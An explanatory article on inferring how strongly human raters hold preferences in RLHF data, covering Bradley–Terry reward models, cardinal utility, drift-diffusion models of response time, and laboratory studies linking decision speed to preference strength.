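# Measuring how strongly raters hold a preference from their behavior

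## What a choice between two answers leaves out

Preference strength is how much more a person values one option than another. If one diner orders tea because she likes it slightly better than coffee, and another because coffee makes him ill, their orders look identical. Much of the data used to train AI chatbots has the same problem. Companies ask people to read two answers and choose the better one, and training uses little besides that choice. Researchers can ask people how strong their preference is, or try to infer it from behavior, such as how long the choice took.

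### From choices to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the training method it is named after, RLHF, into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. Third, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. AI judges now supply part of the preference data, though Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows the proportions of human and AI data for the latest models.

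Raters, the people who compare or score the outputs, typically see a prompt with two answers side by side and pick one. The chosen answer only has to be better than the other, and both may be wrong. Many forms also ask how much better it is. A common five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used an eight-point scale in its early work, but its engineers still reduced each rating to a binary label before they fitted the reward model. Lambert reports that other projects did the same.

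The reward model is usually a language model with one small layer added, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number. To connect such numbers to choices, engineers use the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

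P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 3 about 95%, and a gap of 5 more than 99%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

To fit the reward model, engineers have it score the chosen and rejected answers, use the formula to compute the probability of the rater's choice, and adjust the model to raise that probability. They do this by minimizing −log P(chosen over rejected), averaged over all comparisons. For each comparison, the strength of the training signal that widens the gap between the two scores equals one minus the probability that the model already gives to the rater's choice. It doesn't depend on how much the rater cared. If the model currently gives two pairs the same score gap, the signal is equally strong for a pair where the rejected answer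 has a misspelled word and one where it recommends a lethal drug dose.

### A risky action and a safe one

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that must choose between two actions. One usually turns out well but occasionally ends in catastrophe, and the other is reliably mediocre. Suppose a rater's choices show that they prefer the good outcome to the mediocre one, and the mediocre one to the catastrophe. The system still cannot tell which action to take, because the choices don't show how strong each preference is.

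For example, suppose a risky action leads to a good outcome 95% of the time and a catastrophe otherwise, while a safe action always leads to a mediocre outcome. Let the mediocre outcome be worth 0 to the rater and the catastrophe −10. If the good outcome is worth 1, the risky action averages 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, so the system should take it. If the good outcome is worth only 0.2, the average is −0.31, and the system should take the safe action. A rater with either set of values would rank the three outcomes in the same order.

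Training a language model involves such trades even when no single answer is a gamble, because a change that improves some answers makes others worse. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tracked 100 held-out comparisons during a run of direct preference optimization, a method that trains the language model on choices without a separate reward model. Average performance improved, but the model fit 27% of the comparisons worse at the end than at the start. They illustrate a bad trade with two models compared on three prompts. The first model fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. The second does better on the other two prompts, in spelling and style, but these improvements are worth only 0.2 units each, so counting wins would favor the second model two to one despite its much smaller total benefit.

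They also prove that no training procedure can pick the best achievable model for every possible set of preferences if it is given only which answer won, no matter how many comparisons it uses. Such a procedure can still do well for some sets of preferences, and RLHF has produced useful models from binary labels for years.

Knowing the strength of a rater's preferences also helps with prediction. If a rater finds A better than C by 3 units and better than B by only 0.5, then B must be better than C by 2.5 units, although nobody has compared the two. The bare choices, "A over C" and "A over B", don't show whether B or C is better. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that this extra structure should help a reward model judge pairs that no rater has seen, even in settings with no risk.

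### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Economists call the value a person places on an option its utility, and they distinguish two ways to interpret utility scores. Ordinal utility records only the order of the options, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 mean the same as 300, 2 and 1. In cardinal utility, the difference between two options' scores is also meaningful and represents the strength of the preference between them, so scores of 300, 2 and 1 mean that the person prefers the first option to the second far more strongly than the second to the third.

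One way to measure it is with gambles. In the example above, a researcher can offer the rater a choice between the mediocre outcome for sure and a gamble between the good and catastrophic outcomes, then vary the odds until the rater has no preference. The rater who values the good outcome at 1 becomes indifferent when the chance of getting it is about 91%, and the rater who values it at 0.2 becomes indifferent at about 98%. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's choices among gambles meet a few conditions of coherence, those choices determine the person's utilities except for the zero point and the size of the unit.

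Utilities inferred from choices can't be compared directly between raters, because their scale is arbitrary. Multiplying all of one rater's utilities by ten changes none of that rater's choices, even between gambles, so a difference of 3 for one person and 1 for another is no evidence that the first cares more. The Bradley–Terry model sets the unit by how consistently each rater chooses, with one unit being the gap at which the rater picks the answer with higher utility 73% of the time. A careless rater will therefore get smaller gaps than a careful one, even if the two care equally. Whitfill and Slocum make raters comparable by dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation. This is a reasonable convention, but it assumes that everyone's preferences have the same spread.

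A single utility number per answer simplifies even one person's preferences. Lambert points out that preferences drift as people label more examples and depend on how the screen presents the options. A person may also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Fang and colleagues quantify the simplification by noting that 100 items have 4,950 pairwise probabilities, which the Bradley–Terry model has to produce from 99 free parameters.

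### What repeated choices reveal

In principle, the Bradley–Terry model can estimate the strength of a preference from choices alone, because raters choose more consistently when their preference is stronger. The formula is run backwards, from how often a rater picks each answer to the gap between the answers' scores. If a rater sees the same pair 100 times and picks A 73 times, the gap is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. If the rater picks A 95 times, the gap is about 2.9.

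How often a rater chooses an answer shows how strongly they prefer it only if their choices vary. Whitfill and Slocum compare removing an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. In both cases, nearly everyone would choose the improved answer every time. Both frequencies would therefore be near 100%, and the formula would assign the two preferences about the same strength.

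The more practical problem is that raters' judgments are rarely repeated. Preference datasets typically hold one comparison per pair of answers, according to Whitfill and Slocum. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) required at least two labels on each comparison and could use only a small subset of one dataset, because most of its pairs had only one rater. Cost is presumably part of the reason. Lambert puts a smaller data contract at around $500,000, and a second label on an old pair uses money that could have paid for a label on a new pair.

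A single choice between two answers is compatible with a utility gap of any size, even one that favors the rejected answer. If each answer's score could be fitted independently, one choice would push the estimated gap to infinity, because widening the gap always makes the recorded choice more probable. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that reward models mostly avoid this because a neural network tends to give similar answers similar scores. Thousands of related comparisons therefore partly substitute for repeated comparisons of the same pair. In their simulations, where the true utilities were known, the gap sizes estimated by a model trained only on 50 choices correlated with the true sizes at about 0.5. So choices carry some information about preference strength, and any additional signal has to improve on what a reward model already learns from them.

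### Strength, confidence, consistency and agreement

If one rater judges a pair ten times and picks A seven times, the 70% measures that rater's consistency, whereas if ten raters judge the pair once each and seven pick A, it measures agreement among raters. Agreement of 70% might come from seven people who love A and three who hate it, or from ten people who barely care.

Confidence, a rater's degree of belief that the choice is right, is also different from strength of preference. A rater can be certain that one answer is missing a comma but hardly care. The same rater may care a great deal about choosing the safe one of two recommended drug doses but be unsure which it is.

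Experiments on food choice show that confidence and consistency do not always change together. Brus, Aebersold and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of confidence in value-based choice*, had 33 people rate foods twice, choose between pairs of them and report their confidence in each choice. A choice counted as consistent if the person chose the food they had rated higher on average. A larger difference in value raised both consistency and confidence. But consistency fell, and confidence did not, when a person's two ratings of the foods had varied more. When both foods were appealing, confidence rose without an increase in consistency. In standardized units, the total value of the pair affected confidence more than five times as much as the difference in value did (0.28 against 0.05).

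In *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets*, an experiment with three options at a time, people choosing from a more valuable set were also more confident but no more consistent. If this carries over to AI answers, a rater facing two excellent answers may report high confidence in a choice that was nearly random. Lee and Coricelli (2020), in *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making*, found that how certain people are of the value they place on each option affects consistency, confidence and response time separately from the difference in value. The three-option experiment reproduced the effect on confidence but showed none on consistency.

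Raters' choices are less consistent over time than the word "preference" suggests. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of AI answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, including 73.9% of the 46 where they had first said "much better" and 58.6% of the 29 where they had first said "slightly better". This fits the idea that stronger preferences are steadier, but with so few comparisons, chance alone could produce a difference of that size. It is harder to dismiss the finding that raters did not prefer the same answer again in about a quarter of the "much better" comparisons.

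*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, the same rater often gave similar items scores at least 15 points apart. Some of those gaps may be legitimate, since the items were similar but not identical.

Raters can still agree closely. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of 40,476 human-labeled comparisons, has a weighted kappa of 0.890, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This supports treating the labels as a shared standard, but it doesn't show whether any of the raters felt strongly. Agreement is also sometimes irrelevant, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where participants judged answers that drew on their own histories and no second rater could have judged in their place.

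### Signals in behavior

Raters' behavior while they work can provide other evidence of how strongly they hold a preference. The main candidate is response time, measured from when a comparison appears to when the choice is recorded. Other candidates are hesitation, re-reading, gaze, mouse movement, and edits or changes of mind after an answer. Response time has a well-developed theory, the drift-diffusion model. In this model, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries, so close choices tend to take longer. A web page can log most of these signals without extra effort from the rater, but precise gaze data usually require an eye tracker.

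## Why close choices take longer

A rater usually needs longer to choose between two answers of similar quality than between a good one and a bad one, even though the choice matters less when the answers are similar. In the drift-diffusion model (DDM), this happens because people work out what they prefer from repeated observations, and a small difference in value takes more observations to detect than a large one.

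### How the model works

Krajbich (2026), in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, traces the idea to a statistical procedure that Abraham Wald published in 1945 for deciding between two hypotheses with as little data as possible. Psychologists later applied it to human choices, first about things such as moving dots and remembered words, and then about preferences.

Suppose a rater keeps a running score while comparing answers A and B. Everything they notice, such as a clear explanation in A or a wrong date in B, moves the score one step toward A or one step toward B. They choose once the score is 10 steps from where it started. *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) illustrates the diffusion model with random walks of this kind. If 60% of the steps favor A, the rater chooses A about 98% of the time and takes 48 steps on average. If 55% of the steps favor A, the rater chooses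 A 88% of the time and takes 76 steps on average. With 55% of the steps still favoring A, a less cautious rater who chooses at 6 steps from the start would take 32 steps on average but choose A 77% of the time.

The DDM is the continuous version, with tiny and very frequent steps. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, write the evidence at time t as

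E(t) = r·t + B(t)

In this model, the drift r is the average rate at which evidence builds up, and it equals the difference in utility between A and B. B(t) is Brownian noise, which averages zero and has a variance of t at time t. The rater picks A if the evidence reaches the boundary at +a first, and B if it reaches the boundary at −a first. The response time is the time this takes plus the non-decision time, which covers reading, perceiving and clicking. The unit of evidence is arbitrary, so researchers usually fix the amount of noise and measure the drift and the boundary relative to it.

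Two formulas follow:

P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ar))

mean decision time = a · tanh(ar) / r

The function tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 when x is large. At r = 0, where the rater is indifferent, the mean decision time is a².

If a researcher ignores response times, only the formula for the choice is left, which is the Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of 2ar. That gap combines strength of preference (r) with caution (a). A rater with r = 1 and a = 2 picks A 98.2% of the time, and so does a rater with r = 2 and a = 1, although the second rater's preference is twice as strong. Their response times differ, however, with the first rater taking 1.93 units of time on average and the second taking 0.48.

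A ratio connects choices and decision times to preference strength. If each choice of A counts as +1 and each choice of B as −1, the average signed choice divided by the mean decision time equals r/a, or r when a = 1. At the moment of choice, the evidence stands at +a or −a, so its average is a times the mean signed choice. That average also equals r times the mean decision time, because the noise averages out to zero. Setting the two expressions equal gives the ratio.

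For the two raters above, r/a is 0.5 for the cautious rater and 2 for the other, and their choice frequencies give ar = 2 for both. Multiplying r/a by ar gives r², which is 1 for the cautious rater and 4 for the other, so choices and times together recover the strengths of 1 and 2. In *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model*, Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2019) prove a more general result for boundaries that change over time. If the model is right, enough repeated choices between the same two options, along with their response times, determine both the drift and the boundary. They also use this result to build a test of the model, which checks whether the observed response times match the distribution implied by the recovered drift and boundary.

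### Where time helps and where it doesn't

With the boundary set at a = 1, the formulas give these values:

| Preference strength r | Probability of choosing the preferred answer | Mean signed choice | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.197 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.762 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.999 | 0.25 |

Between r = 2 and r = 4, the choices barely change. The rater picks the less preferred answer once in 56 comparisons at r = 2 and once in about 3,000 at r = 4, and nobody collects enough repeated judgments to notice the difference. The mean time, however, falls by half. Near a tie, the choice probability changes more than the mean time. A preference of 0.2 moves the choice probability from 50% to 60%, but shortens the mean time by little more than 1% from the indifferent rater's average of 1.00.

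Individual times also vary widely around these means, with a standard deviation of 0.80 at r = 0.2 and 0.32 at r = 2. The standard error shrinks to the size of the difference between strengths of 2 and 4 after about 57 choices but only 2 decision times. For the difference between 0.2 and indifference, it takes about 25 choices or 3,750 decision times. Response time is therefore most useful for comparisons so lopsided that choices carry almost no information, and it adds very little for close ones.

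Response time also helps when a pair has only one judgment, because the choice alone puts no limit on the size of the gap. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) give the joint probability of a choice and its time under the DDM. For one observation, that probability is highest when the drift equals a divided by the decision time. With a = 1, a rater who picks A after 0.5 units of time has a most likely drift of 2 toward A. This estimate is very noisy but finite, and a model can average many such estimates.

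All of this assumes that the researcher knows the decision time, but a web page logs the full response time. Suppose every response includes 0.5 units of non-decision time and the researcher forgets to subtract it. The ratio is then 1.33 for a true strength of 4, and 0.13 for a true strength of 0.2. The error is worst for strong preferences, where response time was supposed to help most, because the decision takes up so little of the response time.

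More basically, the model may not fit the task at all. Ratcliff and McKoon recommend it only for decisions that people make in a single stage, with mean response times under about 1 to 1.5 seconds. In *Modeling Response Times for Two Choice Decisions*, Ratcliff and Rouder (1998) suspect that people facing much longer decisions make several attempts at deciding, some of which fail. Raters need more than 1.5 seconds just to read two paragraphs, and they may also check a fact or work through some code. The formulas may still describe the broad pattern in such tasks, but this doesn't follow from the original theory.

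### Why choice and time are independent in the simple model

In the simple DDM, once the drift and the boundary are fixed, the time a rater takes to choose doesn't depend on which answer they pick. For example, if r = 1 and a = 1, the rater picks A 88% of the time, in both their fastest and their slowest choices.

Every path of evidence that ends at +a has a mirror image that ends at −a at the same moment. Because the drift favors A, the original path is e^(2ar) times as likely as its mirror image. This factor is the same for every path that ends at +a, however long it takes, so the odds of choosing A over B are the same whenever the choice is made, about 7.4 to 1 in this example.

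The distribution of response times depends on the size of the preference but not on its direction, so only the choice indicates which option the rater prefers. For a given pair and rater, the response time provides evidence about the drift beyond what the choice provides.

Experiments almost always contradict the independence of time and choice. Ratcliff and McKoon report that errors tend to be slower than correct responses when a task is hard or the instructions stress accuracy, and faster when it is easy or the instructions stress speed. In 1978, Ratcliff explained the slow errors by letting the drift vary from trial to trial. Suppose half the trials have a drift of 0.2 and half have a drift of 2, again with a = 1. Most choices of the less preferred option come from the low-drift trials, which are also slower. Choices of the less preferred option therefore take 0.97 on average and choices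 of the preferred option take 0.67, even though time and choice are independent within each half. Letting the starting point vary produces fast errors, because a walk that starts near the wrong boundary can reach it quickly.

The two repairs affect the measurement of strength differently. Echenique and colleagues show that the ratio of mean signed choice to mean time still equals r/a when the starting point varies, as long as the starting point averages zero. But variation in drift distorts the ratio. In the example with drifts of 0.2 and 2, the average drift is 1.1, but the pooled ratio is only 0.79 because the weak preferences take up more of the total time.

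### Races, shifting attention and falling boundaries

The DDM tracks a single quantity, the evidence for A minus the evidence for B. Race models keep a separate total for each option, and the first total to reach a threshold determines the choice. *The simplest complete model of choice response time* (Brown and Heathcote, 2008) proposes a race model called the linear ballistic accumulator, in which each total rises in a straight line and doesn't affect the others. The model extends easily to more than two options.

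In a race model, the response time is the winner's finishing time, so it depends on how good the options are as well as on the difference between them. Echenique and colleagues derive the mean response time for a version in which the starting distances and speeds follow log-normal distributions. In their formula, raising the value of both options by one unit does not change the choice probabilities but divides the mean time by about 2.7. A researcher who used the DDM on such data would conclude that raters care more about the difference between two excellent answers than about an equal difference between two poor ones.

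In a race model, a stronger preference can even make the choice slower. If one of two equal options is made worse by two units and the speeds are uncorrelated, the same formula gives a rise in the probability of choosing the better option from 50% to 84%, while the mean time roughly doubles. The choice takes longer because the worse option is now slower and less likely to finish early by luck. In the DDM, making the worse option worse always speeds up the choice. Echenique and colleagues found that the DDM predicted people's choices between earlier and later payments better than the log-normal race did. This is some reassurance, though choosing between payments is very different from choosing between pages of text.

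In Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend's decision field theory, from 1993, the person still keeps a running comparison of the options, but their attention moves between attributes, so the evidence at any moment depends on which attribute they are considering. Suppose A reads better than B but contains an error, and a rater notices style before accuracy. With a low boundary, the rater quickly picks A, while with a high one they continue long enough to notice the error and pick B. A fast choice may therefore reflect what caught the rater's attention first rather than a strong overall preference.

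In decision field theory, old evidence can also fade, which pulls the total back toward zero. This slows choices more when the preference is weak, because a strong preference can bring the total to the boundary before much evidence has faded. The time difference between close and easy choices would then be larger than in the DDM, so a given slowdown would indicate a smaller change in preference strength.

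Other researchers question whether the boundary is constant. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, ask when a person should stop thinking if each moment of thought carries the same penalty. If the person knows how much better one option is but not which one, a constant boundary is optimal. Evidence that is still near zero after a long time is just bad luck in that case, so the person should continue as if they had just started.

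But people rarely know the size of the difference in advance. When they don't, a long stalemate suggests that the options are about equally good. More thought would gain little, so they should settle for less evidence as time passes. The optimal boundary therefore falls toward zero, eventually in proportion to 1/t.

Choice and time are then no longer independent. The odds of choosing the preferred option at a given moment are e^(2rb), where b is the boundary's height at that moment. With r = 1, a boundary of 1 gives a probability of 88%, a boundary of 0.5 gives 73%, and a boundary of 0.25 gives 62%. So a slow choice is evidence of a weak preference, and it is also less likely to match the rater's usual choice. Both are reasons to give it less weight when training a reward model.

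Their theory also gives a reason not to compare decision times across different kinds of choices. They expect a person to take longer to choose between two apartments than between two lunches, even if the difference in utility is the same, because the person starts out less certain how much the apartments differ. Similarly, a rater might take longer to compare two medical answers than two limericks, even if their preference between the medical answers is no weaker.

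Fudenberg and colleagues prove that any finite boundary is optimal for some cost of time, so optimality alone doesn't determine the boundary's shape. Krajbich lists falling boundaries and leaking evidence among the topics researchers still debate.

### What times reveal without a diffusion model

Each of these models assumes a particular process in the rater's head. In *Time will tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) ask what a researcher can conclude from much weaker assumptions. They suppose that the difference in utility a person feels between two options varies from one occasion to the next around its true average. On each occasion, the sign of the difference determines the choice, and a larger difference in either direction produces a faster choice. The researcher doesn't need to know how the differences are distributed or exactly how speed depends on them.

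Under such weak assumptions, choices alone don't even show which option a person prefers on average. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give the example of a person whose appetite for risk varies from day to day, and who chooses between $1 for sure and a 1-in-20 chance of $20. The person takes the sure dollar 60% of the time. Yet the gamble has the higher average utility, because its advantage can reach 2.31 on days when the person is more willing to take risks, while the dollar's advantage never exceeds 0.83 on cautious days.

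Response times can provide what is missing. Suppose a person chooses between x and y many times. Let p be the share of choices that go to x, and let F_x(t) and F_y(t) be the shares of the x choices and the y choices that the person has made by time t. The theorem concludes that x has at least as high a utility as y if

F_y(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] · F_x(t) for every t

If a person has chosen x at least as often as y before every possible deadline, they like x at least as much as y. If they have also chosen x more often than y before some deadline, they strictly prefer x.

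Intuitively, a deadline acts as a threshold of strength. Only large felt differences produce choices before an early deadline, while a later deadline also allows time for smaller ones to do so. If the person has chosen x at least as often as y by every deadline, then differences at or above any given threshold favor x at least as often as y. The average difference therefore can't favor y.

Suppose x wins 60 of 100 choices, but y leads by 15 to 10 among those made in the first second. The condition fails, and the researcher can't draw a conclusion, because the 40 choices of y might reflect very strong preferences. In the gambling example, the fastest fifth of the choices would all be for the gamble, so a researcher using this test would avoid the mistake of concluding from the count alone that the dollar is better.

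Many models meet this condition. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that data from a DDM always satisfy it in favor of the preferred option, whether the boundaries are constant or falling. Data from any model in which the felt differences vary symmetrically around their average also satisfy it, including the Bradley–Terry model if it includes a link between strength and speed.

The theorem gives the direction of a preference but not its strength. To rank strengths, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also assume symmetry. If a person picks z over x with probability p, the right measure is then the time by which they have made a fraction (1 − p)/p of their z choices, not the mean or median time. For p = 0.8 that is the 25th percentile of the response times for those choices, and for p = 0.9 it is about the 11th. A shorter time at that percentile means a stronger preference. If the person chooses z over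 x slowly and z over y quickly by this measure, they must prefer x to y, even if nobody has ever asked them to compare the two.

Both results need the full distribution of response times for a pair, so a dataset with one judgment per pair isn't enough. The judgments could come from many raters instead of one, and the deadline test would then be about the raters' average utility. But all the raters would need to have the same relation between preference strength and response speed, and a few naturally quick raters could distort the result.

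Speed also depends on how easy two options are to compare. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that when one option is plainly better, people may choose quickly and accurately even if the difference in utility is small. A rater comparing two answers identical except for one misspelled word may choose at once but hardly care. Krajbich describes drift as capturing how difficult the decision is for the person making it, so this pair would get a high drift in the DDM. Treating drift as a measure of preference strength requires an extra assumption, which is least safe when a difference is obvious but trivial.

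## Laboratory evidence on response time and preference strength

The diffusion model predicts that close choices take longer. Response times can measure preference strength only if this effect is also large compared with everything else that makes people fast or slow. Psychologists and economists have tested this with snacks, gambles and sums of money, where they can estimate how much each person prefers one option separately from response times.

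Laboratory results concern two relations between response time and preference strength. A person may take longer over close choices than easy ones. Among people who pick the same option, those who respond more slowly may also have weaker preferences. This second relation is harder to detect because some people respond slowly regardless of how strong their preference is.

### Slower near indifference

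In *Revealed strength of preference*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) analyzed choices about risk, delayed payments and sharing. In the delay task, 41 people each made 216 choices between $25 now and a larger sum, up to $54, after 7 to 200 days. They had three seconds for each choice.

The researchers measured preference strength by first estimating each person's impatience, k, from their choices. An amount x that arrives after D days is worth x/(1 + kD) to that person. Someone with k = 0.02 values $50 in 50 days at $25, so they are indifferent between that offer and $25 now. The k that makes someone indifferent is the question's indifference point, and the further a person's k is from it, the stronger their preference on that question.

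Response times peaked at the indifference point in every task, and the effect was too consistent to be chance. Moffatt (2005), in *Stochastic Choice and the Allocation of Cognitive Effort*, had already found that people spend more time choosing between gambles when they are close to indifferent, even after controlling for the gambles' complexity, the money at stake and practice. *Item memorability has no influence on value-based decisions* also found that people chose faster when the options differed more in value, while differences in memorability had no such effect.

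### How much of the variation strength explains

In *The Allocation of Time in Decision-Making*, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009) asked 712 people 27 questions, such as whether they would prefer $54 today or $55 in 117 days. The difference in value between the two payments explained 54% of the variance in the average response time per question, and 70% when the researchers estimated separate discount rates for small, medium and large sums.

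But each average covers many people, which removes most of the noise. Suppose strength explained only 1% of the variance in single response times, and the remaining variation was independent from person to person. Averaging each question over 100 people would divide the remaining variance by 100, so strength would explain about half of the variance in the averages. Single response times were very noisy. In one of the three studies that supplied the data, answers took 3.4 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8 seconds, and one took 59 seconds.

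In *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time* (Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues, 2010), eight students rated 50 snacks from −2 to 2, then made 750 choices between pairs of snacks under each of two sets of instructions. Each pair appeared for 20 milliseconds, and the students chose by looking left or right. When the instructions let them wait until they were sure, they took 616 milliseconds on average if the snacks' ratings differed by one point and 517 if they differed by four.

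That 99-millisecond effect is smaller than the variation in a single student's response times. The reported standard errors imply standard deviations of about 110 to 275 milliseconds, depending on the student. If every student had the average slope and the rating differences were distributed as in random pairs, preference strength would explain roughly 1% to 9% of the variance in a student's individual response times. The true share may be higher, since a five-point rating is a crude measure of how much someone likes a snack.

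Differences between the students were even larger, with average response times ranging from 436 to 811 milliseconds. Anyone who pooled the raw times would therefore learn more about which students were slow than about which snacks they strongly preferred.

When the students were told to choose as quickly as possible, they took an average of 433 milliseconds if the snacks' ratings differed by one point and 401 if they differed by four. This 32-millisecond drop was about a third of the drop without time pressure. The students picked the snack they had rated higher 76% of the time, compared with 83% without pressure.

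Milosavljevic and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model to both conditions. Time pressure lowered the average boundary, the amount of evidence needed to make a choice, from 0.102 to 0.060 but left the effect of value on drift almost unchanged. The students' preferences were apparently just as strong, but the students chose with less evidence. Non-decision time made up about 82% of the average response time under pressure, compared with 66% without it. If raters hurry through a batch of comparisons, their response times may likewise carry less information about preference strength.

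The same experiment supports interpreting drift as preference strength. When the researchers estimated drift separately for each rating difference, it increased nearly linearly with the difference. The ratings came from a separate task, so fitting the model to the choices did not create this relationship.

### Choices that people later reverse

If slow choices reflect weak preferences, people should be more likely to change them when they face the same question again. Konovalov and Krajbich checked this in two tasks that presented every question twice. In the delay task, the median time was 1.36 seconds for choices that people later reversed and 1.17 seconds for choices they later repeated. In a task with gambles, the medians were 2.36 and 1.4 seconds.

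Even after the researchers controlled for the estimated difference in value, slow choices were more likely to change. Response time therefore seems to contain some information that the person's average preferences do not. One explanation is that drift varies from trial to trial, as in Ratcliff's account of slow errors. Another is that people start out leaning toward one kind of option, such as the gamble, and take longer to choose against it.

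The researchers also split each person's choices into a fast half and a slow half, and checked how often the person picked the option that their estimated preferences favored. Across the tasks, people did so in 79% to 96% of fast choices and 71% to 90% of slow ones. Slow choices are less reliable on average, but most still agree with the person's other choices, so a long response time isn't enough to identify a mistake.

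Switching choices on a repeated pair is also an imperfect sign of weak preference. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) had people choose between the same lotteries several times and found that task difficulty and cognitive load couldn't explain why their choices varied. The variation was related to conflicts between prominent features of the lotteries, such as the probabilities of extreme outcomes. A rater may similarly alternate between a clearer answer and a more complete one because both qualities matter a lot to them.

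### Ranking people who made the same choice

Comparing people requires a question that everyone answers. In another of Konovalov and Krajbich's experiments, all 61 participants first decided whether to accept an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. A person who gives losses 1.6 times as much weight as equal gains would be indifferent. Forty-four people refused the gamble, and their choices alone don't show which of them disliked losses most.

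People who refused slowly tended to be less averse to losses, as estimated from all 30 of their choices. The rank correlation was 0.43, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match in order. If the underlying data are roughly bell-shaped, the faster of two people who refused would be the more loss-averse one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the 17 who accepted, the correlation was similar, at 0.41, but with so few people it could be due to chance.

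The researchers then took the questions with the most lopsided answers from their other tasks and kept only the people who had given the popular answer. They ranked these people by their median response time over several questions. The rank correlations with preferences estimated from all of a person's choices ranged from 0.50 to 0.84. People who took longer to give the popular answer tended to be closer to giving the other one.

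These correlations are surprisingly high, given that the rankings did not correct for people who are slow in general. But each comes from only 19 to 26 people. With 19 people, a correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true value from about 0.05 to 0.8. The participants also answered the same questions under the same conditions, whereas raters may work on different prompts with different levels of care.

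### Recovering preferences from times alone

Response times can even reveal which option a person prefers if they answer several related questions. Suppose someone takes five seconds to choose between $25 now and $40 in two weeks, but nobody records the choice. The researcher then raises the delayed payment to $50. If the person answers faster, they were probably already leaning toward waiting, and the larger payment made the choice easier. If they answer more slowly, they were probably leaning toward the immediate payment.

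Konovalov and Krajbich applied this idea to whole sets of questions in two ways. One method was to fit a DDM to people's response times without using their choices. The other, much simpler method was to take the slowest 10% of a person's choices, calculate the preference that would make the person indifferent on each of those questions, and average the results.

The researchers compared both estimates with the preferences they had estimated from choices. In the table, the "ranking" column gives the rank correlations for people who chose the same option, with the number of people in brackets.

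| Task | Choices per person | Ranking | DDM, times only | Slowest 10%, times only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | 276 | 0.50 (19) | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Money now or later | 216 | 0.59 (25) | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Sharing when the other person has more | 48 | 0.50 (26) | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Sharing when the other person has less | 72 | 0.84 (20) | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The simpler method did better in every task. Its estimates from response times had correlations of 0.44 to 0.71 with the estimates from choices, so they accounted for about 19% to 50% of the variance between people in the choice-based estimates. It also predicted people's choices better than a baseline that gave everyone the same preference, except in the task where the correlation was 0.44.

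The DDM in the table assumes that everyone has the same boundary and non-decision time. When the researchers estimated these separately for each person, three of the four correlations rose to between 0.53 and 0.74, and the fourth fell to 0.09. They also had to exclude 16 of the 39 people in the delay task because the model couldn't produce usable estimates for them. Correcting for each person's caution is sensible, but even 216 response times per person may be too few to do it without also using their choices.

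Slow answers are more informative about preference strength than fast ones. In a drift-diffusion model (DDM) with a boundary of 1, an indifferent person takes longer than 1 unit of time in 37% of choices, while someone with a preference strength of 4 does so in about 1 in 2,000. Fast answers distinguish the two people less well. About 59% of choices at strength 4 take less than 0.25 units, but so do 9% of choices at indifference. One slow answer is therefore good evidence against a strong preference, if nothing else slowed the person down.

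Chabris and colleagues also estimated impatience from response times alone, but for whole groups. These estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with estimates from choices, though across only three groups. With separate estimates for small, medium and large payments, the correlation was 0.82. They caution that the match doesn't mean researchers should estimate impatience from response times.

Both studies used options with known amounts, delays and probabilities, so the researchers could calculate what preference would make a person indifferent between the options in each question. There is no known formula for doing this with written answers, such as two explanations of photosynthesis.

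### Predicting new choices

Researchers usually have both choices and response times, and using both can improve predictions. *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times and a model of the decision* (Clithero, 2018) reports two experiments in which a drift diffusion model (DDM) fitted to both predicted new choices better than a logistic model fitted to choices alone. The DDM also predicted new response times. Without response times, the simple DDM is equivalent to a logistic model, so the improvement in predicting choices presumably comes from the times.

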